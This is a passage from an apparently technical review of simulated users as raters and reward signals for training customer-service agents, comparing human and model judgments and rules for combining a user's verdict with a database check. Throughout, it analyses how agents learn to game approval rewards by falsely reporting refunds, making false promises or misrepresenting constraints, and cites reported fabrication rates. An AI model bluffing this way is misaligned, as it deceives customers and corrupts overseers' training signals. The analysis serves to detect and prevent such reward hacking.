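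Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose accuracy as a rater was about average. It rated the experience of using the agent more generously than people did, scoring it 1.11 points higher for human-likeness on a three-point scale and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again on a five-point scale. Its task completion ratings were slightly lower than people's, by 0.15 points on average. Disagreements in both directions can cancel out in an average, so this small difference doesn't establish that GPT-5.1 and the participants agreed about particular conversations.

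Across all the survey questions, the models' ratings were off by an average of 22% to 38% of the scale. Being good at imitating customers evidently doesn't make a model good at judging as they do. The most accurate model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, had the writing style least like a real customer's of all 31, and the three least accurate were all trained to imitate people.

(People scored far better on this measure, with an error of about 3%. But each conversation had only one participant, so that figure must compare people who had different conversations. It probably reflects averages over many ratings, which makes it a poor ceiling for the models.)

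The simulated customers also behaved differently from people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never wrote messages of three words or fewer, which made up 29% of people's messages. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, a participant replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, whereas GPT-4o apologised and offered the agent something else to do. The agent passed the state check 63.6% of the time with people. It passed more often with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. A customer who smooths over mistakes also leaves less evidence of them in the conversation for later raters.

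In a test with GPT-5-mini, a prompt told the simulated customer to act more like a person by revealing information gradually, pushing back and showing frustration. This made the customer less polite, but it moved success rates further from those seen with real people.

Using GPT-5 to screen the human data may have inflated the models' agreement with people. The screening was based partly on whether the survey answers seemed to reflect the conversation, and the researchers kept only the data that passed. An author also checked 51 conversations and agreed with GPT-5 on 43 of them, with a kappa of 0.6. If GPT-5 rejected honest answers because they didn't seem to fit the conversation, the remaining participants would agree with language models more than people in general do.

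### When people and the state check disagree

Zhou and colleagues also compared the participants' answers with τ-bench's state check. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and failed or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. They therefore reported success about as often whether the agent had passed or failed. Given the overall pass rate of 63.6%, their answers matched the check about 53% of the time, with a kappa of roughly zero.

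Some of this disagreement is only about what counts as "success". When participants chose the survey's separate answer for a policy refusal, the conversation passed the state check 81% of the time. In those passing conversations, participants may have understood what happened but not counted a correct refusal as a success. The 33% probably includes many of these cases, but they can't account for the 70.6%, where the records were wrong even though people said the task was done.

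The GAUGE audit also found almost no relationship between people's ratings and the state check, but Bodhwani and colleagues drew the opposite lesson. They treat the check as the truth and conclude that satisfied raters are often mistaken. Zhou and colleagues treat people's judgments as what matters and conclude that the check fails to capture them. A lack of correlation is compatible with either view. The studies also differ in ways that affect the result:

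| | Zhou and colleagues | Bodhwani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | The people who played the customer | Three outside readers |
| Question | Did the agent complete your task? | How satisfying was the service? |
| Evidence | Brief, messages and traces of tool use | Messages only |
| Conversations | 495, all with one agent | 150, some with deliberately weakened agents |
| Failed the state check | About 36% | 57% |

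The interface showed participants some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, so the 70.6% can't be explained just by saying that they couldn't see what the agent had done. An attentive participant might have noticed that a refund command was missing. But participants had neither the company's policy nor the expected final state, and some remarked only that the traces made the agent seem long-winded. They were also playing a role, so they had less reason to look than someone waiting for their own money.

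Faulty answer keys are another explanation. Cuadron and colleagues' estimates of the attainable scores imply that about 73 of the 495 conversations would have failed because of bad data. Even if the agent actually succeeded in all 73 and the participants rightly said so, they would still have accepted roughly 54 of the other 107 failures, or about half.

Participants may also have caused some of the failures. If someone forgets to mention the lamp, the records will be wrong even though the agent did everything the person asked. The participant's "yes" may then be a fair verdict on the agent. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of these conversations and sorted the failures by whether the agent, the user or the environment caused them.

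The state check is still probably a better guide than the participants' answers to whether the records ended up correct. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts disagreed with it on only about a tenth of τ²-bench tasks. The original tasks have more faults, but even a check that was wrong three times as often would be more reliable than answers that hardly vary with the result. The participants are the authority on whether the agent was efficient or pleasant to deal with, which the check does not measure. Their ratings of these qualities were nearly the same whether the agent had passed or failed, as one would expect if they could not see most failures.

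Neither study had experts decide the disputed cases. In about 127 of Zhou and colleagues' conversations, the participant thought the task was done but the conversation failed the check. Reading those conversations with the full tool log and a corrected answer key would show how many of the disagreements came from a mistake by the participant, an error in the check or a request that the participant never made.

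### Averages agree better than single conversations

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report much better agreement in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people got help from nine language models with a mathematics problem or with writing a document. Each person then rated the interaction from 1 to 10. GPT-4o played the user in the same tasks, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored those conversations.

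The correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing with a basic prompt that had the simulator reason before each message. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also had a profile of the person it was imitating. For tutoring, the best profile covered only how the person interacted, such as the length of their messages and how they gave feedback. For writing, it also included their knowledge and preferences.

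The researchers drew these profiles from the same human conversations they compared the simulations with. A developer simulating new customers wouldn't have that advantage.

The study also lets us separate the effect of using a model as the rater from the effect of simulating the user. When GPT-4o rated the real people's conversations, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. When simulated users also replaced the people in the conversations, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. At least for writing, simulating the conversation reduced agreement more than having a model rate it did.

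However, these are correlations between averages. Dou and colleagues grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type, which gave 27 groups of about 17 conversations for each task. Averaging removes much of the considerable noise in individual ratings. When two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, their ratings differed 85% of the time, and by more than one point 56% of the time.

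A simple model shows how much averaging can help. Suppose two raters agree about the quality of each group but otherwise vary independently, and their ratings of single conversations correlate at r. The correlation between their averages over k conversations is then:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and k = 17, this is 0.81. So a correlation of 0.77 between group averages could come from raters who barely agree about individual conversations. A developer choosing between assistants needs only the averages, but GRPO rewards each attempt individually.

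Naous and colleagues report much lower agreement for single replies. Ratings from their prompted Gemma simulators, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, correlated with the reference ratings at 0.37 to 0.42. Training with hidden evaluations raised the correlations to between 0.39 and 0.45. Larger models did better, but training added only about 0.02 to 0.05 at each of the three sizes.

In this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the reference ratings with access to the user's next message; they were not people's own ratings. When the same model played the user and rated each reply without seeing that message, it reached only 0.49. The next message apparently contains a good deal of information about what the user thought, and a simulated user must rate the reply before that message exists.

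### Agreement with which people?

An average over all customers can hide large differences between them. Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They compared results on the state check, not opinions, so the study concerns the simulated user as a conversation partner rather than as a judge. It is still relevant to verdicts, because a verdict on an unrepresentative conversation is of limited use even if the model judges that conversation well.

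The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. This selection fixed the average simulated success rate at 50%. The error is the average gap between the human and simulated success rates across the six levels, weighted by the number of human conversations at each.

| US participants | Success rate | Error |
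|---|---|---|
| Standard American English speakers | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English speakers | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

For the first group, the overall success rate was almost exactly what the simulation predicted, but the typical gap at a given difficulty was nearly 12 points. Among participants aged 55 and over, the two groups had success rates of 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second had only 22 people. Success rates in the other three countries didn't differ significantly from those of young American participants. However, the simulated customer matched Indian participants less closely (18.9 points) than young speakers of Standard American English (13.0).

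Some of the error may come from the way the researchers assigned difficulty. People succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks that the simulated customer had never completed in five runs, but an agent with a 25% chance of succeeding at a task still has about a 24% chance of failing all five. This problem affects every group of participants in the same way, so it doesn't explain the difference between dialects.

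In GAUGE, an anxious simulated customer and a sceptical one had their tasks completed equally often, but the satisfaction ratings for their conversations differed by 1.2 points out of 7. A developer who uses such ratings as a reward should compare attempts with the same customer personality. Otherwise, the agent will get higher rewards when it happens to get an easygoing customer.

Making simulated customers more lifelike doesn't reliably bring an agent's success rate closer to its rate with people. Kantharuban and Mueller tried several ways of giving simulated customers a personality. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer, a method called PPol was the most natural on one of their two measures. But the agent's success rate was then 34 percentage points away from its rate with people, compared with 21 points when the simulator had no added personality. Kantharuban and Mueller's own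 method reduced the gap to 12 points.

They also had simulators imitate a particular participant on the task that person had done, and compared whether the agent succeeded in the simulated and the original conversation. On a measure where random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1, the best result was 0.62. Some of the disagreement comes from variation in the agent's own behavior, since even the same person might get a different result on a second try.

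### What raters are asked and shown

The agreement figures in these studies sound comparable but describe different things:

| Study | What the raters judged | Unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naous and colleagues, trained simulators | Quality of a reply, with references inferred by Gemini | One reply | ρ = 0.39 to 0.45 |
| Dou and colleagues, best profiles | Quality of the interaction | Average of about 17 conversations | ρ = 0.70 to 0.77 |
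| Bodhwani and colleagues, two judges | Satisfaction | One conversation | ρ = 0.83 to 0.85 |

In the third row, two language models predicted the human panel's satisfaction almost as well as the panel's members predicted one another's (0.85). But the panel's satisfaction was unrelated to task success, so the models' accuracy does not prove that they were ready to replace people.

Simulated users can change their verdicts considerably when they see more evidence. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that use websites on behalf of simulated users, who rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 when the agent reports back and again after checking the site. For actions that had failed, the average rating fell from 3.55 to 2.39. The second rating is also flawed, because it measures the result against the original goal. If the user later asked the agent to stop at a draft, an agent that correctly stopped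 there would get a lower rating for not submitting it.

The judge that agrees most with people has specific questions to answer and plenty of evidence. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tests agents that carry out requests on a simulated phone, such as booking the user's usual restaurant. Each task has a list of requirements, such as making a reservation, choosing the right restaurant, and booking for the right time and number of people. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, marks each requirement as met or not, using the agent's actions, the screenshots, the final answer, the user's profile and any details that only the user was supposed to know.

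On 100 runs that people also marked, the judge agreed with them about task success 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.94. These figures imply that about 50% agreement would be expected by chance, so the sample must have contained a fairly even mix of successes and failures. A judge that accepted every run would have agreed with people only about half the time. The judge disagreed with people on three runs, so it made at most three false accepts.

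But the people used the same list as the judge. Their agreement means that Claude Sonnet 5 applies the list much as a person would, but the list may still leave out things the user cares about. For the kettle and the lamp, people and models would probably agree almost perfectly on whether the order system contains a refund to the original card. They would agree less on whether the agent was helpful, which can't be inferred from whether the refund was made, or vice versa.

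### Agreement after training begins

The agreement figures in these studies all come from conversations with agents that hadn't been trained to satisfy the raters being tested. Such training can raise a rater's false-accept rate even when the rater itself hasn't changed, as in the example of the forgotten lamp, and the percentage agreement may still be high.

Suppose the shop's agent again succeeds in 900 of 1,000 episodes, and it falsely reports a refund in only five of the 100 failures. The simulated customer accepts those five reports as true and judges every other episode correctly. Its verdicts match the facts 99.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.97, so a developer could reasonably decide to use them as the reward. During training, the false reports earn the same reward as real successes, and the agent learns to make them in 80 of its 100 failures. The same customer's verdicts now match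 the facts 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31, and its false-accept rate has risen from 5% to 80%.

Asking people to rate new conversations may not reveal the problem. If they also believe the false reports, they will agree with the simulated customer in every episode, before and after training. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, buyers rated the two assistants about equally until they learned whether their product met the requirement. The comparison has to use conversations from the current agent, and the raters have to know whether the refund arrived.

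## Combining the user's verdict with a check of the database

A state check catches an agent that reports a refund it never made. The customer's verdict catches an agent that makes the refund and then explains it badly. A developer who has both scores may want to use both, but GRPO needs one number per attempt, and the rule that produces this number decides whether bluffing still pays. (An agent bluffs when it reports a failed task as done.)

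### Five rules

Let c be the result of the state check, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Let u be the simulated user's verdict, where 1 is full approval, 0 is none, and a graded rating can fall in between. The reward R can then follow any of these rules:

- Product: R = c × u, so an attempt must satisfy both.
- Weighted sum: R = wu + (1 − w)c, where w is the weight on the user's verdict.
- Gate: R = c × (1 − b + bu), where b is between 0 and 1. A failed check earns nothing, and the user's rating only ranks the attempts that pass.
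- Veto: R = c if u is at least some threshold t, and 0 otherwise.
- Agreement: R = c if the two scores agree. If they don't, the developer drops the attempt from training.

The gate equals the product when b is 1 and the state check alone when b is 0. The veto also equals the product if the user can only answer yes or no, but differs from it when the user gives a graded rating and the threshold is low. A rating of 3 out of 5 then leaves the agent's reward unchanged, while a 1 reduces it to zero.

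### What a bluff earns

Suppose that when a task fails, the simulated customer approves of an honest agent 10% of the time and a bluffing one 90% of the time. The state check wrongly passes 5% of failures, whatever the customer thinks. When the task really succeeds, the customer accepts it 95% of the time and the check passes it 85% of the time, again independently. The average rewards are:

| Rule | Honest failure | Bluffed failure | Gain from bluffing | Real success |
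|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's verdict alone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| State check alone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Gate with b = 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.008 | 0.84 |
| Agreement (remaining attempts only) | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

Under the sum, a bluff earns half the reward for fooling the customer, even if the check catches it. Under the product, a bluff earns something only when the check also makes a mistake, so the gain falls to a tenth. The gate reduces the gain further, to 0.04b.

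The last column shows the drawback of the product, which rewards only 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%, of real successes. Most of the loss comes from the state check, which fails 15% of them by itself. An agent can learn despite occasional random failures of this kind, but a faulty answer key fails the same good solution every time.

The product's small gain depends on the customer and the check making independent mistakes. Independence is more plausible for a language model and a program than for two language models, which often make the same mistakes.

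The agreement rule looks excellent in the last column but poor in the bluffs column. Most bluffs fail the check but are accepted by the customer, so the scores disagree and the developer drops 86% of bluffs. The developer drops only 14% of honest failures. The rest stay in the group with a reward of 0 and get a negative advantage, so training discourages admitting failure but doesn't penalize most bluffs.

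If the remaining attempts in a group average 0.5, and a dropped attempt counts as zero difference from that average, an honest failure ends up 0.425 below the average and a bluff only 0.025 below. This gap of 0.40 is as large as under the equal-weight sum. A developer can avoid the gap by dropping only the attempts that pass the check but displease the customer, and giving 0 to every attempt that fails the check.

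### Why a small weight may not help

With w at 0.05, the sum's gain from bluffing is also 0.04, so a developer might keep the sum and give the customer little weight. But GRPO can cancel the effect of the small weight. If all eight attempts at a hard task fail the check, but one bluffs and wins the customer's approval, the rewards are 0.05 and seven zeros. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the bluff gets an advantage of +2.65 at any positive weight, the same as a lone real success would get. Under the product or the gate, all eight attempts get 0 and the agent learns nothing from the task.

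*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, analyses the general problem. GRPO gives two attempts the same advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. In the shop, a bluff would get as large an advantage as a real, well-explained refund when each is compared with the same honest failure. The paper's method normalises each reward separately within the group, applies the weights, and then rescales the result across the whole batch. Before that rescaling, the lone bluff would get 0.05 × 2.65, or about 0.13.

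Liu and colleagues also found that weights are an unreliable way to set priorities. If one objective is much easier than another, the model often pursues the easy one whatever the weights. They recommend a form of gate that gives the easier reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold. Models trained this way did better on the priority objective than models trained with a larger weight on it. The experiments had no simulated customers, and this one balanced the correctness of mathematics answers against their length. But customer service can also have one objective that is easier than the other, since writing "refunded" is easier than getting a broken tool to issue a refund.

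*OpenReward* (2025) compared a gate and a sum while training a model to judge long answers with the help of tools. The model earned a reward for a correct judgment and a bonus for choosing suitable tools. With the gate, it got the bonus only if its judgment was correct, and doubling the bonus made little difference. With the sum, it got the bonus whether or not the judgment was correct, and it learned to search excessively.

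### Refusals that displease the customer

Suppose a customer only wants to exchange a clearance lamp, which the shop's policy forbids, so the agent should leave the database unchanged. One agent explains the rule, and the customer is annoyed. Another falsely tells the customer that the new lamp is on its way, and the customer is delighted. Both agents pass the state check because neither changed the database.

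| Rule | Honest refusal | False promise |
|---|---|---|
| State check alone | 1 | 1 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 1 |
| Gate with b = 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Agreement | Dropped | 1 |

Every rule that uses the customer's verdict gives the false promise the higher reward. The state check's assumed 5% error rate doesn't prevent this, because on these tasks the check passes every agent that leaves the records unchanged. Such tasks make up 38% of τ-bench's airline set, so adding a simulated customer's approval to a state check could make an agent less honest than the check alone would.

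A veto with a low threshold does less harm because a merely disappointed customer doesn't trigger it. The developer can also identify these tasks in advance, since the required state equals the starting state, and set b to 0 for them. The honest refusal and the false promise then receive the same reward, which is fairer but still doesn't discourage lying.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in a training environment for customer-support agents at Uber. When the reward depended only on the outcome, about 40% of the rewarded episodes contained a misrepresented constraint, and about 3.8% of episodes contained a fabrication. The paper doesn't give a sample size or explain how these rates were measured, so they are only a rough indication.

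Uber's environment therefore adds a check that compares factual claims in the agent's reply with what the tools returned. Write f = 1 if the claims match and 0 if they don't. The gate then becomes:

R = c × f × (1 − b + bu)

The false promise about the lamp now gets a reward of 0, and the honest refusal gets 0.8. The customer's rating can only distinguish a clear, considerate refusal from a curt one, which is a reasonable use for it. Arora and colleagues also count the records before and after an episode to catch unwanted additions, such as a return opened for the toaster.

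*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) has a simpler rule for tasks where the right response is to do nothing. The agent gets 1 if it makes no tool calls and 0 otherwise. This suits requests that no tool can help with, but a shop's agent usually has to look up the order to learn that the lamp was a clearance item, and the rule would penalise it for looking. The rule would also give 1 to an agent that made a false promise without calling any tools.

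### Solutions the check did not foresee

When Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded an airline passenger's cabin so that it could change the flights, the passenger got what they wanted, but the attempt failed the state check. The product, the gate and the veto all give such a solution a reward of 0. The sum gives it half the full reward, but it gives the same amount to a bluff that leads the user to report success wrongly. The agreement rule discards such solutions, along with most bluffs.

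No formula for combining the two scores can distinguish the cabin upgrade from the bluffed refund, because in both cases the customer accepts and the check fails. Someone has to look at the tool log, which shows the upgrade but no refund, and add the upgrade to the answer key. Until then, the damage depends on how varied the attempts are. If all eight attempts upgrade the cabin, they all get 0 and training changes nothing. If only one does and another gives the expected refusal, training discourages the upgrade.

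### Tasks with no database

For a consoling talk or a personal statement, c doesn't exist, and the user's verdict may be enough. Other tasks lack a database only because nobody has built one, and the developer can use a substitute for c. Chuang and colleagues have a language model infer the database from the tool calls. A developer can also grade the tool use. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) compared this with grading the final answer on 925 human-labelled attempts. The same large Qwen model's judgments matched the labels 74.6% of the time when it graded whether the tool use was complete, and 65.3% when it graded the answer.

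Another substitute is to require several verdicts to agree. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes a system called ZeroGUI that queries a judge model several times about an attempt's screenshots and requires a unanimous vote. This is equivalent to multiplying the verdicts, and it reduces false accepts, except when the judge makes the same mistake every time.

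If a developer trains an agent on both refunds and advice, but checks the database only for refunds, bluffing learned from the user's verdicts on advice could spread to refunds. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, an agent trained only on giving advice began to lie about bookings.

### What disagreement reveals

Both scores are worth recording even if the reward uses only one of them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 700 of 1,000 attempts and bluffs in half of its 300 failures. With the same assumed rates, there are about 242 attempts that the customer accepts and the check fails:

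| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent bluffed | 128 |
| The task succeeded and the check was wrong | 100 |
| The agent admitted failure and the customer accepted anyway | 14 |

A reviewer who reads these 242 attempts will find most of the bluffs, and all of the successes that the check missed except the few that the customer also rejects. A reviewer who read 242 attempts chosen at random would find only about 36 bluffs.

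Sorting the disagreements by task saves more work. If the simulated customer accepts and the database check fails on nearly every attempt at one task, the answer key is the first thing to inspect. If this happens on only two of eight attempts, and the tool log for those two contains no successful refund, the agent probably claimed to have issued a refund when it hadn't. The simulated customer will cause some disagreements itself, for example by asking for something outside its brief.

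When the check passes but the customer objects, the agent may have done the work and explained it poorly, or correctly refused a request. The check may also be incomplete. If it tests only for the refund, it can pass even when the customer is right to complain about a missing lamp.

After every update, a developer can plot the share of attempts that the customer accepts but the database check rejects. If this share rises during training and the tasks haven't changed, the agent is probably learning to bluff. The developer can spot this trend without reading any of the attempts.

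These comparisons miss any failure that passes on both scores, such as the false promise about the clearance lamp. A reviewer should also read some attempts on which the scores agree, especially on tasks where the right response is to refuse.

### What current systems reward

Developers who have a database mostly leave the simulated customer's opinion out of the reward. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task in accordance with its instructions and 0 otherwise. It argues that this simple reward lets an agent find its own way through a conversation and prevents it from collecting partial rewards for well-formatted tool calls.

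In *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, the simulated user ends the episode when it decides that all its requirements have been met. Its opinion doesn't otherwise affect the reward, which is 1 only if the final state equals the target. A language model then looks for attempts in which the simulated user invented or left out information, and excludes them from training. This resembles the agreement rule, but *AutoForge* drops an attempt because the model has identified an error by the simulated user. If the simulated user followed its instructions but the agent misled it into believing the task was done, the attempt stays in the group and scores 0.

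Zeng and colleagues justify their pure database reward with a warning that an agent rewarded by a judge may learn to hold convincing conversations without reliably making the right change. To give partial credit, they count the rows that still differ from the target:

progress = 1 − (differences now / differences at the start)

If the kettle and the lamp each require a change to one row, an agent that completes only the kettle has a progress score of 0.5. A developer who combines this score with a customer's rating should add the rating bonus only at full progress. Otherwise the agent could do the easy half, persuade the customer to drop the rest, and still earn the bonus.

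*EnvFactory* (2026) uses a weighted sum of two scores, neither of which comes from a user. One measures how well the tool calls match a reference sequence and the other measures whether the final database is correct, with a penalty for long sequences. It uses both because a task can often be done in several valid ways, so neither the reference calls nor the final state is enough to determine whether an attempt was correct.

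*Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to combining a conversation with evidence from tools. In most of its environments, a single frozen model with about 30 billion parameters plays the customer, makes up the tools' replies and judges the result. The judge receives the customer's request as a numbered list of questions, and the reward is the share of questions the judge considers resolved. A question that needs facts about the customer or the system counts only if the answer rests on a successful tool call. The reward drops to 0 if the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row.

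This works like a product applied to each item, so writing "refunded" without a refund call should earn nothing for that item. The weak point is that one model fills all three roles. If it wrongly reports a successful refund while simulating the order system, it may well accept that refund when judging. Koa completed 87% of 97 customer-management tasks, about eight more tasks than the model it started from, which completed 79%. That comparison covers the whole training process, so it doesn't show how much the reward design contributed.

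Two systems train on the simulated user's reaction together with another signal. One is Meituan's service agent. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the other in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*. They use the simulated user's emotion after each reply, scored +1, 0 or −1 and compared with its emotion after alternative replies, and add a separate reward for the whole dialogue that depends on task success. They report that adding emotion improved task success and users' sentiment overall, with mixed effects on how accurately the system expressed information.

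The emotion reward in that system doesn't depend on success, so the design is closer to adding the two rewards than to making one conditional on the other. The agent could still earn the emotion reward for a turn in which it cheerfully made a false promise. The reported rise in task success suggests this wasn't a major problem there, perhaps because a pleasant conversation also helps clear up misunderstandings.

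### The Cambridge telephone experiments

Researchers at Cambridge met the same problem in the early 2010s, with people instead of simulated customers. Paid callers used a telephone system to find places to eat and drink. Each caller had an assigned task, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. Every call therefore had two scores, the caller's verdict and a check of whether the system had supplied everything in the task.

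In 2011 Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, trained the system on the callers' verdicts alone, over 2,960 calls from 252 people. They then compared the verdicts with the check:

| System | Completed tasks rated successful | Uncompleted tasks rated successful |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 80% | 26% |
| During training on callers' verdicts | 94% | 57% |
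| Trained with a simulated user | 94% | 68% |

As the system improved, the callers' discrimination fell from 54 points to 37 and then 26. The system in the last row had never trained on callers' verdicts, so it can't have learned to exploit them. Gašić and colleagues suggest that people easily notice failure when a system behaves erratically, but tend to report success once it sounds sensible. If so, this tendency may be stronger with today's agents, which sound far more sensible than that system did.

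The researchers then tested the agreement rule on 1,952 recorded calls. The two scores agreed on 1,362 of them, and a system trained on only those did clearly better with a simulated user than one trained on all 1,952. *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013) applied the rule during live training and kept 1,081 of 1,274 calls. Callers rated 96.8% of the resulting system's calls successful, compared with 93.5% and 91.2% for two systems trained on a simulated user. The systems differed in their training conversations as well as their reward, so the comparison shows that the rule can work but not how much it helped.

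In many of the discarded calls, neither the system nor the caller had failed. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a caller whose task was to get a restaurant's phone number and address. The caller asked only for the phone number and was satisfied, but the check marked the call as a failure because the system hadn't mentioned the address. According to *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015), paid users strayed from the task and caused this kind of failure in at least 20% of calls. In that paper's experiment, it took about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones under the agreement rule.

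A neural network that predicted success from the course of the conversation replaced the agreement rule. Its training data came from simulated users, who stated their whole goal carefully enough to make the database check reliable. The network could then score real calls without knowing the caller's task. Callers rated 89.5% of the resulting system's calls successful, compared with 84.9% under the agreement rule.

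The 2016 experiment compared four rewards on the same system, each with 500 usable calls and three training runs. The figures are success rates as judged by callers late in training:

| Reward | Calls rated successful |
|---|---|
| Agreement of caller and check | 85.0% ± 2.1 |
| Network trained on simulated calls | 89.0% ± 1.8 |
| Caller's verdict alone | 90.7% ± 1.7 |
| Model that learns from callers and allows for their mistakes | 91.7% ± 1.6 |

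The last three do not differ significantly at this stage. When training continued to 850 calls, the model that allowed for mistakes reached 90.9%, significantly higher than the 87.1% for the caller's verdict alone. That model requested a verdict only when its uncertainty was high, in about 150 of the 850 calls. It still counted as successes roughly half of the calls that callers considered failures.

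Agreement came last here, although it had done well in 2011, probably in part because the tests differed. The 2011 comparison used a simulated user with a fixed goal, while the 2016 experiment counted callers' approval, a measure that favours a reward based on approval. If callers in 2016 accepted failed tasks as readily as they had in 2011, a 90.7% approval rate could include many incomplete answers. The table therefore can't show which reward produced the system that completed the most tasks.

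The Cambridge results probably also understate the danger of rewarding approval. The 2016 system chose among 20 kinds of action, and a program used a template to turn each choice into a sentence. The system could recommend the wrong pub, but it couldn't invent an excuse or claim to have made a booking it hadn't made.

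## Testing a simulated user before trusting its verdict

All of these rules assume that the simulated customer follows its brief. If it forgets the lamp, it may approve an episode in which the agent never touched the lamp, even though nobody lied. A developer can look for such faults before training and exclude some of the affected episodes. But a customer that follows its brief perfectly can still accept a false report, so its verdict needs a separate test.

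### Faults that spoil a verdict when the agent is honest

Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, read about 50 conversations in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, played the customer. They sorted the customers' failures to follow their goals into five kinds:

| Fault | Share of failures | What it could look like in the shop |
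|---|---|---|
| Forgetting or confusing part of the goal | 33% | The customer asks to return both items |
| Contradicting the brief | 23% | The customer invents a card number |
| Ending at the wrong time | 21% | The customer leaves before the agent has replied |
| Running out of turns | 12% | The conversation reaches its cap before the lamp comes up |
| Fixating on one part | 11% | The customer argues about the kettle and never mentions the lamp |

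Another fault in a simulated user is giving in to the agent. Mehri and colleagues give the example of a customer who accepts a refund in store credit against its instructions. If that customer also judges the task, it produces a false accept. A customer that invents a card number is more likely to produce a false reject, because an honest agent can't complete the refund.

Stronger models make these mistakes too. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 always playing the agent. In 24.4% of the episodes that passed the benchmark's checks, the customer had broken its instructions. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which barely changed the agent's pass rate. Abandoning the goal, stopping early or accepting too little was much rarer but lowered the pass rate by about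 51 percentage points on average.

One simulated telecom customer said that a picture message had gone through, although the customer's last check had failed. An agent rewarded on that customer's verdict would get credit for a repair that never happened, without making a false claim itself.

### Keeping track of each part of the goal

To reduce forgetting, Mehri and colleagues give the simulated user a running record of its goal. A language model splits the goal into small parts, such as a task, a preference or a rule about how to behave, and another model updates the status of each part after every turn. A task is marked incomplete, complete or, if the user tried but the agent or the system prevented them from finishing, attempted. A rule starts as aligned and becomes permanently misaligned once the user breaks it.

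The simulated user receives this record before writing its next message. In the shop, it would show that the kettle is done and the lamp is incomplete. Mehri and colleagues then trained small models to do this tracking themselves, first on example conversations and then with GRPO, using the statuses as the reward. The scores below are the average share of parts that the simulated user handled properly. MultiWOZ is a collection of booking tasks, used here in a harder version.

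| Simulated user | Tasks | Brief only | With the record | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Airline | 81.8% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retail | 82.8% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiWOZ | 72.9% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Airline | 82.7% | 84.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retail | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiWOZ | 61.3% | 63.7% | 75.4% |

The record alone raised scores by up to 5.4 points, but one larger model, Gemma-3-27B, fell from 83.0% to 73.9% on MultiWOZ. Training raised scores in every row, by up to 14.1 points. The models still did worst on rules about behaviour, and the trained Llama model followed only 47% of them on retail tasks.

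The same kind of tracking supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so the models may partly have learned to score well with the tracker. As a check, ten people tracked 30 conversations by hand, and 85.7% of their statuses matched the tracker's.

The tracker works from what the user and the agent tell each other. If the agent falsely writes that it has refunded the card, the tracker may well mark the refund complete. Goal tracking helps a simulated customer remember the lamp, but not check whether the money is coming.

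### Successes with a customer that broke its instructions

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, return to the agenda that Schatzmann and colleagues used in 2007. The simulated customer keeps its remaining tasks in a stack, such as the kettle on top and the lamp below. At each turn, a language model can push a new item onto the stack, pop a finished one, modify one or wait. If the agent asks for the order number, "give the order number" goes on top of the kettle until the customer has answered. The lamp stays on the stack until the model explicitly removes it. A second step writes the customer's message.

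Zheng and colleagues compared ARGUS with five other designs, including the standard τ²-bench customer and one that uses Mehri and colleagues' goal tracking without extra training. On retail tasks, a language-model judge found these faults:

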